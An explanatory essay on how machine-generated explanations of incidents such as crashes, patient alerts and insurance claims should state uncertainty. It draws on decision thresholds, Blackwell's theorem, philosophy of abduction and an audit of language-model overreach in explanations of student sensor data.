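# Stating uncertainty in machine-generated explanations of incidents

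## What an incident explanation is and who acts on it

An incident explanation is a machine-written account of what happened and why, based on partial evidence. The incident might be a road crash, a patient getting worse at home, a payment that looks wrong or a server that stops responding. Software has raised alarms about such events for decades. Newer software, usually built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it), also gathers the evidence and writes a paragraph about the cause. People and other machines then act on that paragraph, for example by paying a claim or sending a nurse.

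A *report* is the explanation as it reaches whoever acts on it. A *confident narrative* is a report that presents one causal story as fact, with no alternatives and no probability. Other reports include *stated uncertainty*, meaning words, numbers or listed alternatives that let the reader judge how likely the story is to be wrong. It is an open question which kind leads to better decisions, and the answer may differ between trades.

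### From raw evidence to a written account

The data behind an explanation depends on the event. A vehicle supplies motion traces, video and locations, a bank supplies transactions, and a hospital supplies vital signs and clinicians' notes. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a tool for engineers who maintain Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across large numbers of servers. When an ordinary alert arrives in the team's chat channel, the tool queries the live system for metrics, logs and the state of each program, then posts a written diagnosis below it. Its instructions require it to cite its evidence by number, list the signals it could not retrieve, and write "Unknown" where it has no evidence. A separate check rejects any diagnosis that lacks the minimum evidence for that type of alert. ARGUS named the right cause in all ten test scenarios,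 but ten planted faults are an easy test, and the six engineers interviewed for the study trusted the diagnoses more than the suggested fixes.

A bare alert reports that a reading has crossed a threshold, and a risk score adds a number for how worrying the case is. Neither makes a claim about cause. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) contrasts alerts with explanations for patients who measure their blood pressure at home. An alert that reads "BP > 140" adds nothing when the patient has had high blood pressure for years. A message that cites a 50-point swing within 24 hours gives the clinician something to check, even if she disagrees about how urgent it is. The bare alert is wrong only if the cuff misread, but an explanation can also pick the wrong facts or link the right ones to the wrong cause.

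### One crash, two reports

A delivery van brakes hard at 02:10 and hits a barrier. The driver does not answer. Two pieces of software write up the same evidence. One produces a confident narrative:

> At 02:10 the driver suffered a medical episode and the van struck a barrier. The driver is unresponsive.

The other produces a four-cause report:

> The most likely cause is a medical episode (55%), followed by sleep or distraction (30%), a driver-assistance fault (10%) and a staged event (5%). The vehicle was observed to brake hard at 02:10 and hit a barrier, and two calls went unanswered. The driver appears to be still in the cab and unable to answer, but this is an inference. There is no cabin video, no word from anyone at the scene, and no driver-assistance log, which would show whether the driver or the software braked.

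The percentages are invented and come from no real system.

The confident narrative has a 55% chance of being right, according to the figures in the four-cause report. But it calls the driver "unresponsive", which sounds like a clinical finding, because the driver didn't answer the phone, and the reader cannot tell that nobody has looked in the cab. This is *epistemic overreach* (claiming more than the evidence can justify), even if the driver did have a medical episode.

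Both reports put the medical episode first. It is the *best-supported interpretation*, the account that the available evidence favours over its rivals. Such an account can still be more likely to be wrong than right, as when one cause has a probability of 40% and three rivals have 20% each.

Philosophers call this inference abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to whatever would best explain it. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) surveys abduction in language models and splits it into two stages, generating candidate explanations and then selecting the best one. It traces the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whose schema is roughly that a surprising fact is observed; if A were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. Either a medical episode or a phone lying in the footwell would make the silence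 from the cab a matter of course. The confident narrative states a suspected cause as fact without any further evidence.

The split into stages also shows a weakness in the four-cause report. Its figures add up to 100, which leaves no probability for an unlisted cause, such as a deer in the road. The example treats the list as complete for simplicity, but a real report should reserve some probability for causes it doesn't list.

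All this is easy to miss when an explanation is well written. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), people rated 240 model responses to decision-support prompts on five-point scales. The average for plausibility was between 3.4 and 4.2, while the average for showing assumptions, sources or reasoning was 2.43. The raters agreed only weakly, so these results are only suggestive.

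### Four decisions that rest on such reports

Different readers of the van report would focus on different lines, because the consequences of a wrong decision matter as well as the probability. An ambulance dispatcher might act on a chance of a medical episode far below 55%. A fleet operator with hundreds of identical vans can hardly ignore a 10% chance of a driver-assistance fault.

An insurer uses an incident report to decide whether the policy covers the loss and how much to pay. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the German insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle small claims for food spoiled when a storm cuts the power. Seven software agents each do one task, such as checking the cover or whether the weather on the day matches the claim, and pass on the result. The last, the audit agent, summarizes the others' decisions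 for a claims professional, who decides on payment. The process takes less than five minutes up to that human review. A later company account, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, adds that possible rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Neither account gives an error rate.

In healthcare, a report usually bears on escalation, meaning how soon a clinician should reach the patient. Kim and colleagues tested Sentinel, a language-model agent that takes a reading from a home device, looks up the patient's records and writes a triage note with one of four urgency levels. One reading, from an 82-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and lung disease, showed a blood pressure of 172/117 and a pulse of 59, down from 111 at her previous reading. Most of the clinicians who graded it chose monitoring. Sentinel classed it as an emergency and listed three possible causes for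 the slow pulse: a new drug, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, or raised pressure inside the skull. The note gave no probabilities and arguably needed none, since Sentinel's reasoning was that any of the three required immediate evaluation. Two physicians who reviewed the case afterwards agreed with "emergency", mainly because of the blood pressure, though they could see Sentinel's reasoning. Every author is affiliated with AnsibleHealth, the company behind Sentinel, and the test ran offline on past readings.

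A fraud investigator has to decide whether a suspicion is worth pursuing. In the van example, that suspicion is the 5% line. *AI for Better Insurance* (Bratanova, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), a consulting report for the Insurance Council of Australia, lists fraud detection among five priority uses of AI in the country's general insurance and describes tools that help identify suspicious patterns of claims. When a tool flags a claim, the investigator still needs to know what triggered the flag. One of Nemo's seven agents checks for signs of fraud, and the outcome goes into the audit summary. Allianz says this summary covers the agents' decisions, while the AI research firm Emerj says it also covers their reasoning. The difference matters a good deal to an investigator, and Allianz does not specify whether the reviewer sees the fraud result as a yes or no, a score or an argument.

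Automated safety systems act before anyone reads an explanation. Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, takes over when the pilot cannot fly, chooses an airport, lands there and announces itself by radio. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure on the way from Aspen to Denver, and Autoland engaged. *Garmin Emergency Autoland deployed for the first time*, published by Flightradar24, transcribes the automated radio message, which gave the aircraft's registration, then "Pilot incapacitation", then the position, the runway and the minutes to landing. The message was much shorter than a written explanation, but it stated the pilot's incapacitation without any uncertainty. According to the plane's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, this was wrong. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali,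 2025) reports the company's statement that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and had chosen to leave the system engaged. The plane landed safely. The same article, written for ABC News, had at first described an incapacitated pilot, based on the radio audio, and now carries a correction.

### Terms for judging a probability

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. Nobody can tell from one crash whether a 55% estimate was well calibrated. Across many reports that give the leading cause a 55% probability, that cause should prove correct about 55% of the time. Checking this requires a record of how cases ended. Allianz compares AI outputs with actual claim outcomes on management dashboards but gives no figures from them. Autoland has almost no record to check, because Daleo (2026) reports only one real-world activation in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped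 With Garmin Autoland*.

A calibrated system can still be useless if it lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to true cases than to false ones. Suppose that 55% of all night-time crashes with a silent driver involve a medical episode (another invented figure). Software that printed "medical episode 55%" on every one of them would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell which crashes were medical. Conversely, a system that gave 95% to every real medical episode and 85% to every other crash would discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated, because none of the crashes it marked 85% would be medical.

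The 55% share of night-time crashes is a *base rate*, which is how common something is among comparable cases before anyone looks at the particular evidence. Base rates can make a system or report look better or worse than it is. In the Sentinel test, 467 readings had a majority verdict from clinicians, and 24 of those (5.1%) were emergencies. Sentinel caught 23 of the 24 and put the emergency label on 33 of the other 443 (about 7%). Even with these rates, only 23 of its 56 emergency labels (41%) matched the clinicians' verdict, because far more readings were not emergencies. If emergencies were ten times rarer, the same two rates would leave about 6 in 100 emergency labels correct. The clinicians were unanimous on only 43% of all the readings, so some of the 33 may have been emergencies.

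*Strength of evidence* is how much good evidence supports a probability, which is separate from how high the probability is. The van's 55% is based on a record of braking and impact and two unanswered calls. With cabin video and the driver-assistance log added, the figure might still be 55%, but it would take far more new evidence to change it. Without them, one call back from the driver could change it substantially.

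Sometimes a system should give no interpretation and instead pass the case to a person or to further checks, which is called *abstention*. Allianz's automated processing of simple claims sends a case to human experts if the system is uncertain. In its German pet insurance, software alone handled 49.7% of claims in 2025. A hospital system in the United States has tried adding a further check to its model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From August 2024 to March 2025, two of its emergency departments used a version in which a language model read the clinical notes whenever the prediction was uncertain. According to the conference abstract *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), clinicians answered 18–22% of alerts with "no infection suspected", compared with 25–30% before the change, and the time to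 antibiotics did not change significantly. The study compared one period with an earlier one, so other changes in those departments may explain part of the drop.

### What the sensor recorded and what the record means

A figure such as 55% can mix doubt about whether the record is accurate with doubt about what it means. The record may be wrong because the van's clock had drifted, making 02:10 the wrong time, or because a loose motion sensor registered a jolt as hard braking. Even if the braking was recorded accurately, somebody still has to work out why the van braked.

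The Autoland flight is an unusually clear case of a wrong inference from a correct record. According to the operator, the cabin did lose pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, The Air Current reports. An automatic descent mode apparently responded to the low pressure, and Autoland then activated. A more accurate pressure sensor would not have changed the radio message, because the error was in inferring from low pressure that a pilot was incapacitated. That inference is reasonable on average, since thin air at that height can disable a pilot who has no oxygen, but these two pilots were wearing masks.

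Doubts about the record require their own remedies. Sentinel's follow-up categories, for example, include equipment repair as well as clinician review. Evidence can also be unavailable. Two of ARGUS's queries failed because the tool had no credentials for the accounts it tried to inspect, and being unable to read a log is not evidence that nothing is wrong.

Suppose the 55% chance of a medical episode holds only if the driver's phone was working. If the phone was flat, the driver's silence is much weaker evidence, and the chance falls to, say, 25%. With a 10% chance that the phone was flat, the overall chance of a medical episode is 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 25% = 52%, which is only slightly lower. But the dispatcher now knows that the state of the phone is one thing to check, and that checking it won't explain why the van braked.

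## When a stated probability is worth more than a bare conclusion

The van report might go to an ambulance dispatcher, a fleet manager and a claims handler. Each has a different decision to make and can get it wrong in two ways. The dispatcher, for example, can send an ambulance to a driver who doesn't need one, or leave a sick driver without help. Whether a 55% chance of a medical episode is high enough to act on depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

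### The action threshold

Let F be the cost of acting wrongly (a false alarm) and M the cost of wrongly not acting (a miss). If the suspected cause has probability p, acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p) × F on average. Not acting is a mistake with probability p, so it costs p × M. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

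The fraction on the right is the *action threshold*. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the dispatcher doesn't need dollar figures. The dispatcher only has to decide how many wasted trips are worth accepting to avoid leaving one sick driver without help. The costs below are illustrative, and the unit differs from row to row.

| Decision | F | M | Threshold | Probability in the report | Average cost of acting | Average cost of not acting |
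|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an ambulance for a medical episode | 1 | 50 | 2.0% | 55% | 0.45 | 27.5 |
| Inspect the driver-assistance system for a fault | 1 | 30 | 3.2% | 10% | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| Deny the claim as staged | 20 | 1 | 95.2% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |

On these figures, the dispatcher should send the ambulance, the fleet manager should inspect the system, and the claims handler should not deny the claim. The inspection is the least intuitive choice because there is a 90% chance that the mechanic will find nothing, but it still costs less than a third as much as skipping it.

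*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1980) applies similar reasoning to medicine and adds the option of ordering a test first, which produces two thresholds. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing, and in between, the doctor tests. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. The claims handler can similarly ask for the driver-assistance log before paying. It makes no sense for the dispatcher to wait for cabin video, because it would change the decision only if it cut the chance of a medical episode from 55% to below 2%.

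### What the confident narrative costs

A reader who believes the confident narrative would still send the ambulance and not deny the claim. But a fleet manager who believes it would have no reason to inspect the driver-assistance system, because the narrative attributes the crash to the driver's health and doesn't mention a fault. In 100 crashes with the same evidence, about 10 would involve a fault. Inspecting all 100 vans would lose 90 units to unnecessary work, while inspecting none would lose 300 to missed faults.

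If the evidence instead made a staged event the most likely cause, at 55%, a confident narrative would present fraud as a fact. A claims handler who believed it would deny the claim, at an average cost of 9 units, compared with 0.55 for not denying it.

A sensible fleet manager would read the narrative less literally, since she may know from past cases how often a driver-assistance fault turned up after the software had written "medical episode". Suppose two equally common kinds of crash produce this narrative, with a 10% chance of a fault in one kind (A) and 1% in the other (B). The average is 5.5%, above her threshold of 3.2%, so she inspects every van. The table shows the average cost for one crash of each kind.

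| What the fleet manager goes by | Crash A | Crash B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrative, taken literally | No inspection, 3.00 | No inspection, 0.30 | 3.30 |
| The narrative, plus the 5.5% average | Inspection, 0.90 | Inspection, 0.99 | 1.89 |
| The fault probability for each crash | Inspection, 0.90 | No inspection, 0.30 | 1.20 |

Readers who know how often the software's explanations are wrong can recover about two thirds of the loss, but recovering the rest takes a probability for each crash. Stated probabilities therefore help less when readers already know this error rate, and more when crashes with the same headline explanation vary widely in how likely that explanation is to be wrong.

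Weather forecasters have measured something close to this. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) describe a user who can pay C for a precaution that prevents a loss of L. The user should act when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. This is the same rule as before, with F = C because a needless precaution wastes C, and M = L − C because missing a needed precaution loses L when spending C would have prevented it. F + M is therefore L.

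They compared a single high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with the centre's ensemble, which runs the model many times and takes the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain. They tested forecasts, made four and six days ahead, of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in 24 hours in Europe in the summer of 2014. On their scale, a perfect forecast has a value of 1 and a decision based only on the base rate has a value of 0. The ensemble was worth more than the single forecast at every ratio of C to L. Users with a high or a low ratio would have done better to ignore the single forecast.

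This is good evidence for the arithmetic but has limits as evidence about incident reports. The two products are separate forecasting systems, so the gap between them isn't purely an effect of stating probabilities. In a cleaner comparison, adding the spread of past errors to the single forecast made it more valuable, although the ensemble was still more valuable in the medium range. The values are also "potential", since they assume that every user applies the threshold correctly. Unlike a forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, a fleet operator may never learn why a van braked.

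Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who went further and wrote that ignoring uncertainty "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value." This overstates the loss for some readers, such as the van's dispatcher, who loses nothing from the confident narrative.

### Blackwell's theorem

In the fleet manager's table, a probability for each crash gives the lowest cost. The figures are invented, and others could have produced a tie, but none could have given the narrative a lower cost than the probabilities, as long as the manager knows what each message implies. This follows from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is better than another for everybody.

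*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats a source as an "experiment", meaning anything whose output depends, partly by chance, on the true state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision maker using it can achieve every pattern of expected losses that the other allows. The paper relates this to a property that later writers call *garbling*. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone whose only access to the truth is A's output could produce B's output from it, perhaps with added randomness.

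The theorem says that A is at least as good as B for every rational reader, whatever the reader's stakes and prior beliefs, exactly when B is a garbling of A. In 1951 Blackwell proved that a garbling is never better than the original, but he proved the converse only for cases with two possible states of the world. Other statisticians then proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

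*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) gives a simple proof of one half of the theorem. If B is a garbling of A, anyone who has A can garble it themselves and then do whatever they would have done with B, so having A can't leave them worse off. The other half, which is harder to prove, says that if B is not a garbling of A, some reader would do better with B. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this by constructing losses and prior beliefs for which B is more useful.

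Turning the four-cause report into a single story is a garbling, because it keeps only the label with the largest percentage and requires no further information about the van. The step can't be reversed, since percentages of 55, 30, 10 and 5 produce the same story as 97, 1, 1 and 1. Rounding 54.7% to 55% is also a garbling, but it rarely moves anyone across a decision threshold.

The theorem concerns averages over many cases, so on a particular night the reader of the confident narrative may do better by luck. It also applies only if the narrative contains no information that the four-cause report lacks. If the narrative mentions a packet of heart medicine on the passenger seat and the report omits it, the narrative is no longer a garbling of the report, and either might be more useful, depending on the reader. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*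 (2026) notes that the ranking is only a partial order, so it leaves many pairs of sources unranked.

### Why added detail makes a story less likely

Suppose the software writes "heart attack" where it had written "medical episode". If 70% of medical episodes in crashes like this one are heart attacks, the probability of a heart attack is 0.55 × 0.70 = 38.5%. If the software adds that the driver braked because he felt the attack coming on, and that happens in half of such cases, the probability falls to about 19%. The story now explains more and is easier to picture, but it is about a third as likely as "medical episode" alone. By the conjunction rule, two things together can never be more probable than either one alone.

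The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this point against reasoning from explanations. He argued that a more informative theory "has more ways of being false", so its power to explain can't be a sign of its truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) replies that this is obvious only when one theory is an extension of the other. "Heart attack" extends "medical episode", so it can't be the more probable of the two on the same evidence. The conjunction rule can't rank "heart attack" against "staged event", because neither extends the other. Added detail also need not lower an explanation's probability when it comes with new evidence. An ambulance crew's heart trace could easily raise the chance of a heart attack above the original 55%, though the chance of a medical episode would then be at least as high.

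The level of detail can even change which cause ranks first. Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, retell an example from Judea Pearl. A patient has an 80% chance of being healthy and a 20% chance of having a fatal disease. If healthy, the patient would take one of eight equally likely holidays. Each combination of good health and a particular holiday has a probability of 10%, so the fatal disease becomes the most probable complete account. In the van's case, if the software split "medical episode" into four equally likely conditions, each would have a probability of about 14%, and sleep or distraction would rank first at 30%. A narrative that gave only the top-ranked cause would then attribute the incident to sleep or distraction, although a medical episode was still more likely. If the software also reported the percentages, the dispatcher could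 add the four conditions together and see this.

Chajewska and Halpern also show that the best explanation of an event may not be the most probable one. In their example, a bag holds 100 coins, of which 99 land heads nine times out of ten and one lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets tails. The tails-biased coin would explain this far better, but the chance that it was drawn is only about 8%, because there is only one in the bag. Software that picks the most satisfying explanation will choose the tails-biased coin, which probably wasn't drawn. Picking the most probable explanation instead, a heads-biased coin, would leave the result surprising.

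They propose scoring each explanation on its probability before the event and on how much it raises the probability of the event. One explanation counts as better only if it is at least as good on both scores. When the scores conflict, as with "rain" and "rain and strong wind" for a wet patch on a sheltered lawn, a useful system should present both explanations and let the user decide. This supports listing alternatives even when one is clearly more probable.

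### When the right explanation isn't on the list

A medical episode explains the van driver's silence well but the hard braking poorly, because people who lose consciousness don't usually brake hard. A deer in the road would explain the braking, and the impact could then have knocked the driver out. The report considers only four causes, and a deer isn't one of them, so comparing those four could not have led to this explanation.

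*A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, restates his "best of a bad lot" argument. Even if the best of all possible explanations were generally true, people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of. Concluding that the best of those is true requires an extra premise, that the true explanation is among them.

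Adding "none of these" makes the list complete, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this hardly improves it, since "none of these" makes no definite predictions and can't compete as an explanation. The option can still have a probability. Suppose the fleet's closed investigations show that one crash in ten had a cause that the original report didn't list. Reserving 10% for "none of these" and scaling everything else down gives a medical episode 49.5%, sleep or distraction 27%, a driver-assistance fault 9% and a staged event 4.5%. The best-supported interpretation is now slightly more likely to be wrong than right. None of the three decisions changes, because the figures are still on the same side of their thresholds.

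Some philosophers would instead restrict the inference. One version, which the encyclopedia attributes to Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton, lets people accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, but nobody has supplied a clear test of "good enough". Theo Kuipers concludes only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, requires people to have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before choosing one, which delays the inference until fairly late in an inquiry. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, separates proposals that revise the rule from replies that call the objection itself fallacious or misguided, so the dispute isn't settled.

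Davey's condition fits an accident investigator who has months to work, but the dispatcher has to act within minutes of the crash, before anyone has read the driver-assistance log. A probability lets her send an ambulance without first accepting any explanation of the crash.

### Hedges that never change

Stating uncertainty helps only if the statement varies with the case. Suppose the software ends every report with "this account may contain errors". The sentence is equally likely to appear whether the account is right or wrong. Its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing it if the account is right divided by the probability of seeing it if the account is wrong, is therefore 1, and reading it gives nobody a reason to change their mind about this particular crash. In Blackwell's terms, the sentence is a complete garbling, because anyone could write it without looking at the evidence.

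A number can have the same defect, as when "medical episode 55%", the base rate for night-time crashes, is printed on every report of one. A decision based only on that base rate has a value of zero on Palmer and Richardson's scale. A new fleet manager who doesn't know the base rate would learn something from the first such report but nothing more from the hundredth.

Readers can't judge cautious wording from a single report. "Probably a medical episode" is informative if the software writes "almost certainly" in some reports and "possibly" in others, and if its more confident explanations turn out to be right more often. If it writes "probably" every time, the word adds no information.

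### The case for a plain verdict

Blackwell's theorem assumes that reading takes no time or effort and that the reader makes perfect use of everything on the page. Real attention is limited, and economists use the term *rational inattention* for deciding on incomplete information because better information would take too much effort to obtain. In the fleet manager's example, case-by-case probabilities saved her 0.69 units over two crashes, or about a third of an unnecessary inspection per crash. If an inspection takes three hours, the probabilities are worth reading as long as that takes less than about an hour per crash, and reading four lines takes far less. The percentages in the van report are worth nothing to the dispatcher, because she would send the ambulance at 55% or at 100%. Whether real readers use probabilities well is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

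A stated probability can also be wrong, and a wrong one can be worse than none. Suppose the software gives a driver-assistance fault a 1% chance in a group of crashes where the true frequency is 10%. A fleet manager who trusts the figure skips the inspection and loses 3 units on average, when she could have lost 0.9. Without the figure, a manager who knew the 10% base rate would have inspected. On Palmer and Richardson's scale, the value of a forecast can fall below zero. Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover someone who takes a bad number at face value, because it assumes a reader who already knows how the source behaves and corrects for it.

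Still, a stated probability doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. The fault probability in the van report could be three times too high and the inspection would still be worthwhile. The dispatcher should still send the ambulance even if the probability of a medical episode is more than 25 times too high. Poor calibration does the most damage when the stated probability is close to the threshold at which the reader would act. Whether real systems are calibrated well enough is an empirical question.

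The problem is harder when an explanation's author has a stake in how the reader acts on it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the economic theory. In its model, a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. If their preferences differ, the sender in equilibrium divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. The closer their preferences, the more informative the messages can be. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and provides a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

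Suppose the van's manufacturer supplies the reporting software, and the probability of a fault is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. The fleet manager wants to match her precautions to the true probability, while the manufacturer wants them 10 points lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual precautions and the level it wants. If the manager believed exact figures, the manufacturer would understate them. It can credibly send at most two messages, "below 70%" and "above 70%", and the manager responds by setting precautions at 35% and 85%, the midpoints of the two intervals. When the true probability is exactly 70%, the manufacturer wants precautions at 60%, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. But a 1% chance of a fault and a 10% chance now produce the same message, and the manager needs to tell them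 apart to decide whether to inspect.

In some versions of this model, both sides are better off when the channel occasionally scrambles messages, because the noise changes what the sender is willing to reveal. More precision therefore isn't always better in this model. That can't happen in Blackwell's setting, where the source is fixed. But the manufacturer could shade a plain story just as easily as a percentage, so a reason to distrust an interested company's exact figures is no reason to trust its confident narratives instead. The model also leaves out later checks. A fleet operator that records its inspection results can eventually notice that faults given a 1% probability turn up one time in ten.

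The theory favours a plain verdict most clearly when a single reader has a known, fixed threshold. If the dispatcher always acts above 2%, the software can compare the probability with 2% and print "send an ambulance" or "don't send". She makes the same decisions as she would with the full percentages, and she reads less. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the general rule that garbling either lowers expected utility or leaves it unchanged, and here it is unchanged. The urgency levels in Sentinel's triage notes are close to this kind of verdict.

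The instruction "send an ambulance" makes no claim about the cause of an incident, so it can be right even when the probability that the driver suffered a medical episode is only 3%. At that probability, the explanation "the driver suffered a medical episode" would almost certainly be false. Software that sends an ambulance only when a medical episode is the most likely cause would delay help for many sick drivers.

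A verdict also stops being a reliable guide when the costs change or someone with different costs reads it. If ambulances are scarce one night and a wasted trip costs 5 units instead of 1, the dispatcher's threshold rises to 5/55, or about 9%. Software still set to 2% would send an ambulance to a crash with a 4% chance of a medical episode, and without the probability she could not see that this was the trip to postpone. The Australian weather research body CAWCR states a related result, that yes-or-no forecasts are worth most to a user whose ratio of cost to loss equals the base rate of the event. The fleet manager and the claims handler, with thresholds of 3.2% and 95.2%, would each need a separate verdict.

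## Audits of generated explanations against the evidence

An auditor can check whether an explanation goes beyond the evidence by comparing each claim with the records the software had, even without knowing the event's true cause. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* for 14,922 explanations of unusual days in the lives of American college students.

### How the audit worked

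The records came from three earlier studies, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, which combined sensor data on sleep, movement and other behavior with students' own reports of their mood. Zhu and colleagues picked 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. If the readings followed a bell curve, about one day in six would meet this threshold, so many of these days may have had no particular cause.

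Three small language models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, each wrote six explanations of each day, one for each combination of three sets of evidence and two prompts. The smallest set of evidence covered activity, sleep and mood over three days. The middle set added signals such as calls and phone use, and the largest added context such as location or the academic calendar.

With the *open* prompt, the researchers asked what may have contributed to the unusual day. With the *evidence-bounded* prompt, they also told the model to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause it couldn't trace to the data, acknowledge gaps and hedge where the evidence was weak. Even the open prompt included reminders to flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted certainty, so the audit compares mild instructions with strict ones and doesn't show what the models would do without any.

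Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged each explanation on 16 yes-or-no items in five groups: unsupported causes, missing context, overconfidence, errors of timing and unsupported diagnoses. The overreach score is the share of items that get a "yes". The confident narrative about the van would get at least five, for a score of at least 0.31, because it names a cause that the evidence doesn't establish, infers a medical condition, overstates its certainty, contains no hedges and fails to mention the missing cabin video. Nearly all of that score comes from one claim, that the driver suffered a medical episode. The score therefore reflects the number of ways an explanation overreaches, not the share of its sentences that are unsupported.

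### Which explanations overreached

The table gives the average score with the open prompt, followed by the average with the bounded one.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
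| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

Across the three models, explanations failed an average of 2.2 to 2.7 items with the open prompt and 1.3 to 1.6 with the bounded one.

Unsupported causes were the main problem. With the open prompt, explanations failed 30–39% of the items about causes, 23–26% of those about confidence and 17–22% of those about diagnosis. They failed only 2–4% of the items about missing context and almost none about timing. The models usually described the day correctly and in order, but then gave a cause, such as stress or fatigue, that the data couldn't establish. The bounded prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced overconfidence.

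A cautiously worded claim such as "This may suggest stress" still counts as overreach if none of the evidence bears on stress. Zhu and colleagues set a demanding standard by telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge and common sense. The four-cause report about the van might also fail some items, because nothing in the record points specifically to a medical episode, and a base rate from past crashes would count only if the software had received it as evidence. But an ambulance dispatcher wants to hear about a possible medical episode long before anyone can prove one. The audit is more useful for checking causes that a report presents as findings than for deciding whether a possibility is worth listing.

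Giving the models more evidence had mixed effects. On StudentLife, the average score with the open prompt stayed at about 0.17 however much evidence they had. The average fell from 0.164 to 0.125 on GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 on CollegeExperience, but the models differed. Llama's score fell to 0.016 on both of these datasets, while GPT-5-nano's rose slightly on all three, for example from 0.193 to 0.215 on GLOBEM. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the riskiest evidence is rich enough to support a plausible story but too weak to establish it. A deadline in the calendar, for example, makes stress a plausible explanation but doesn't show that the student felt stressed.

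A low score can also mean that the model explained very little. In one case, Llama scored zero with an output that listed the day's readings and described sleep as below average.

The bounded prompt made the average score higher, and so worse, in five of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and amount of evidence. Three of these increases were statistically significant, all for Llama with the richer sets of evidence. The largest relative increase was 67%, but the score rose only from 0.016 to 0.026, or about one extra failed item in every six explanations. Qwen's results are a bigger practical worry because the strict instructions cut its overreach on CollegeExperience by only about 6%. A company that tests such a prompt on one model therefore can't assume it will work on another.

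### Whether the judge was right

Two authors independently scored 100 explanations and compared their scores with each other, but they report no comparison with Claude's scores. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all, and their overall scores were strongly correlated (0.817). They also agreed on 86.3% of individual items, but high agreement is expected when most answers are "no". Claude answered "yes" to about 12% of items, and two people answering "yes" at random at that rate would agree about 79% of the time.

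The input to the judge, Claude, included a column showing which prompt had produced each explanation, so Claude may have scored those labelled as evidence-bounded more leniently. Such a bias would not cancel out over thousands of explanations, as random errors largely do. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since it should have helped all three models, and Qwen's scores improved much less than GPT-5-nano's.

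The 16 items also don't cover whether the readings in the data make sense. One of the published examples is a day of supposedly poor sleep for which the record shows 25.67 hours of sleep, which is impossible for a single day. An explanation could repeat that figure and still score zero.

### From students' phones to claims files

The audit can't supply an error rate for insurers, hospitals or banks, because larger models may behave differently and nobody had to act on these explanations. A claims file or a patient's chart often contains direct evidence of a cause, such as a police report or a test result, which a model can justifiably cite. The same file may also contain suggestive details, such as an old diagnosis or a recent increase in cover, that make a story plausible without showing it is true.

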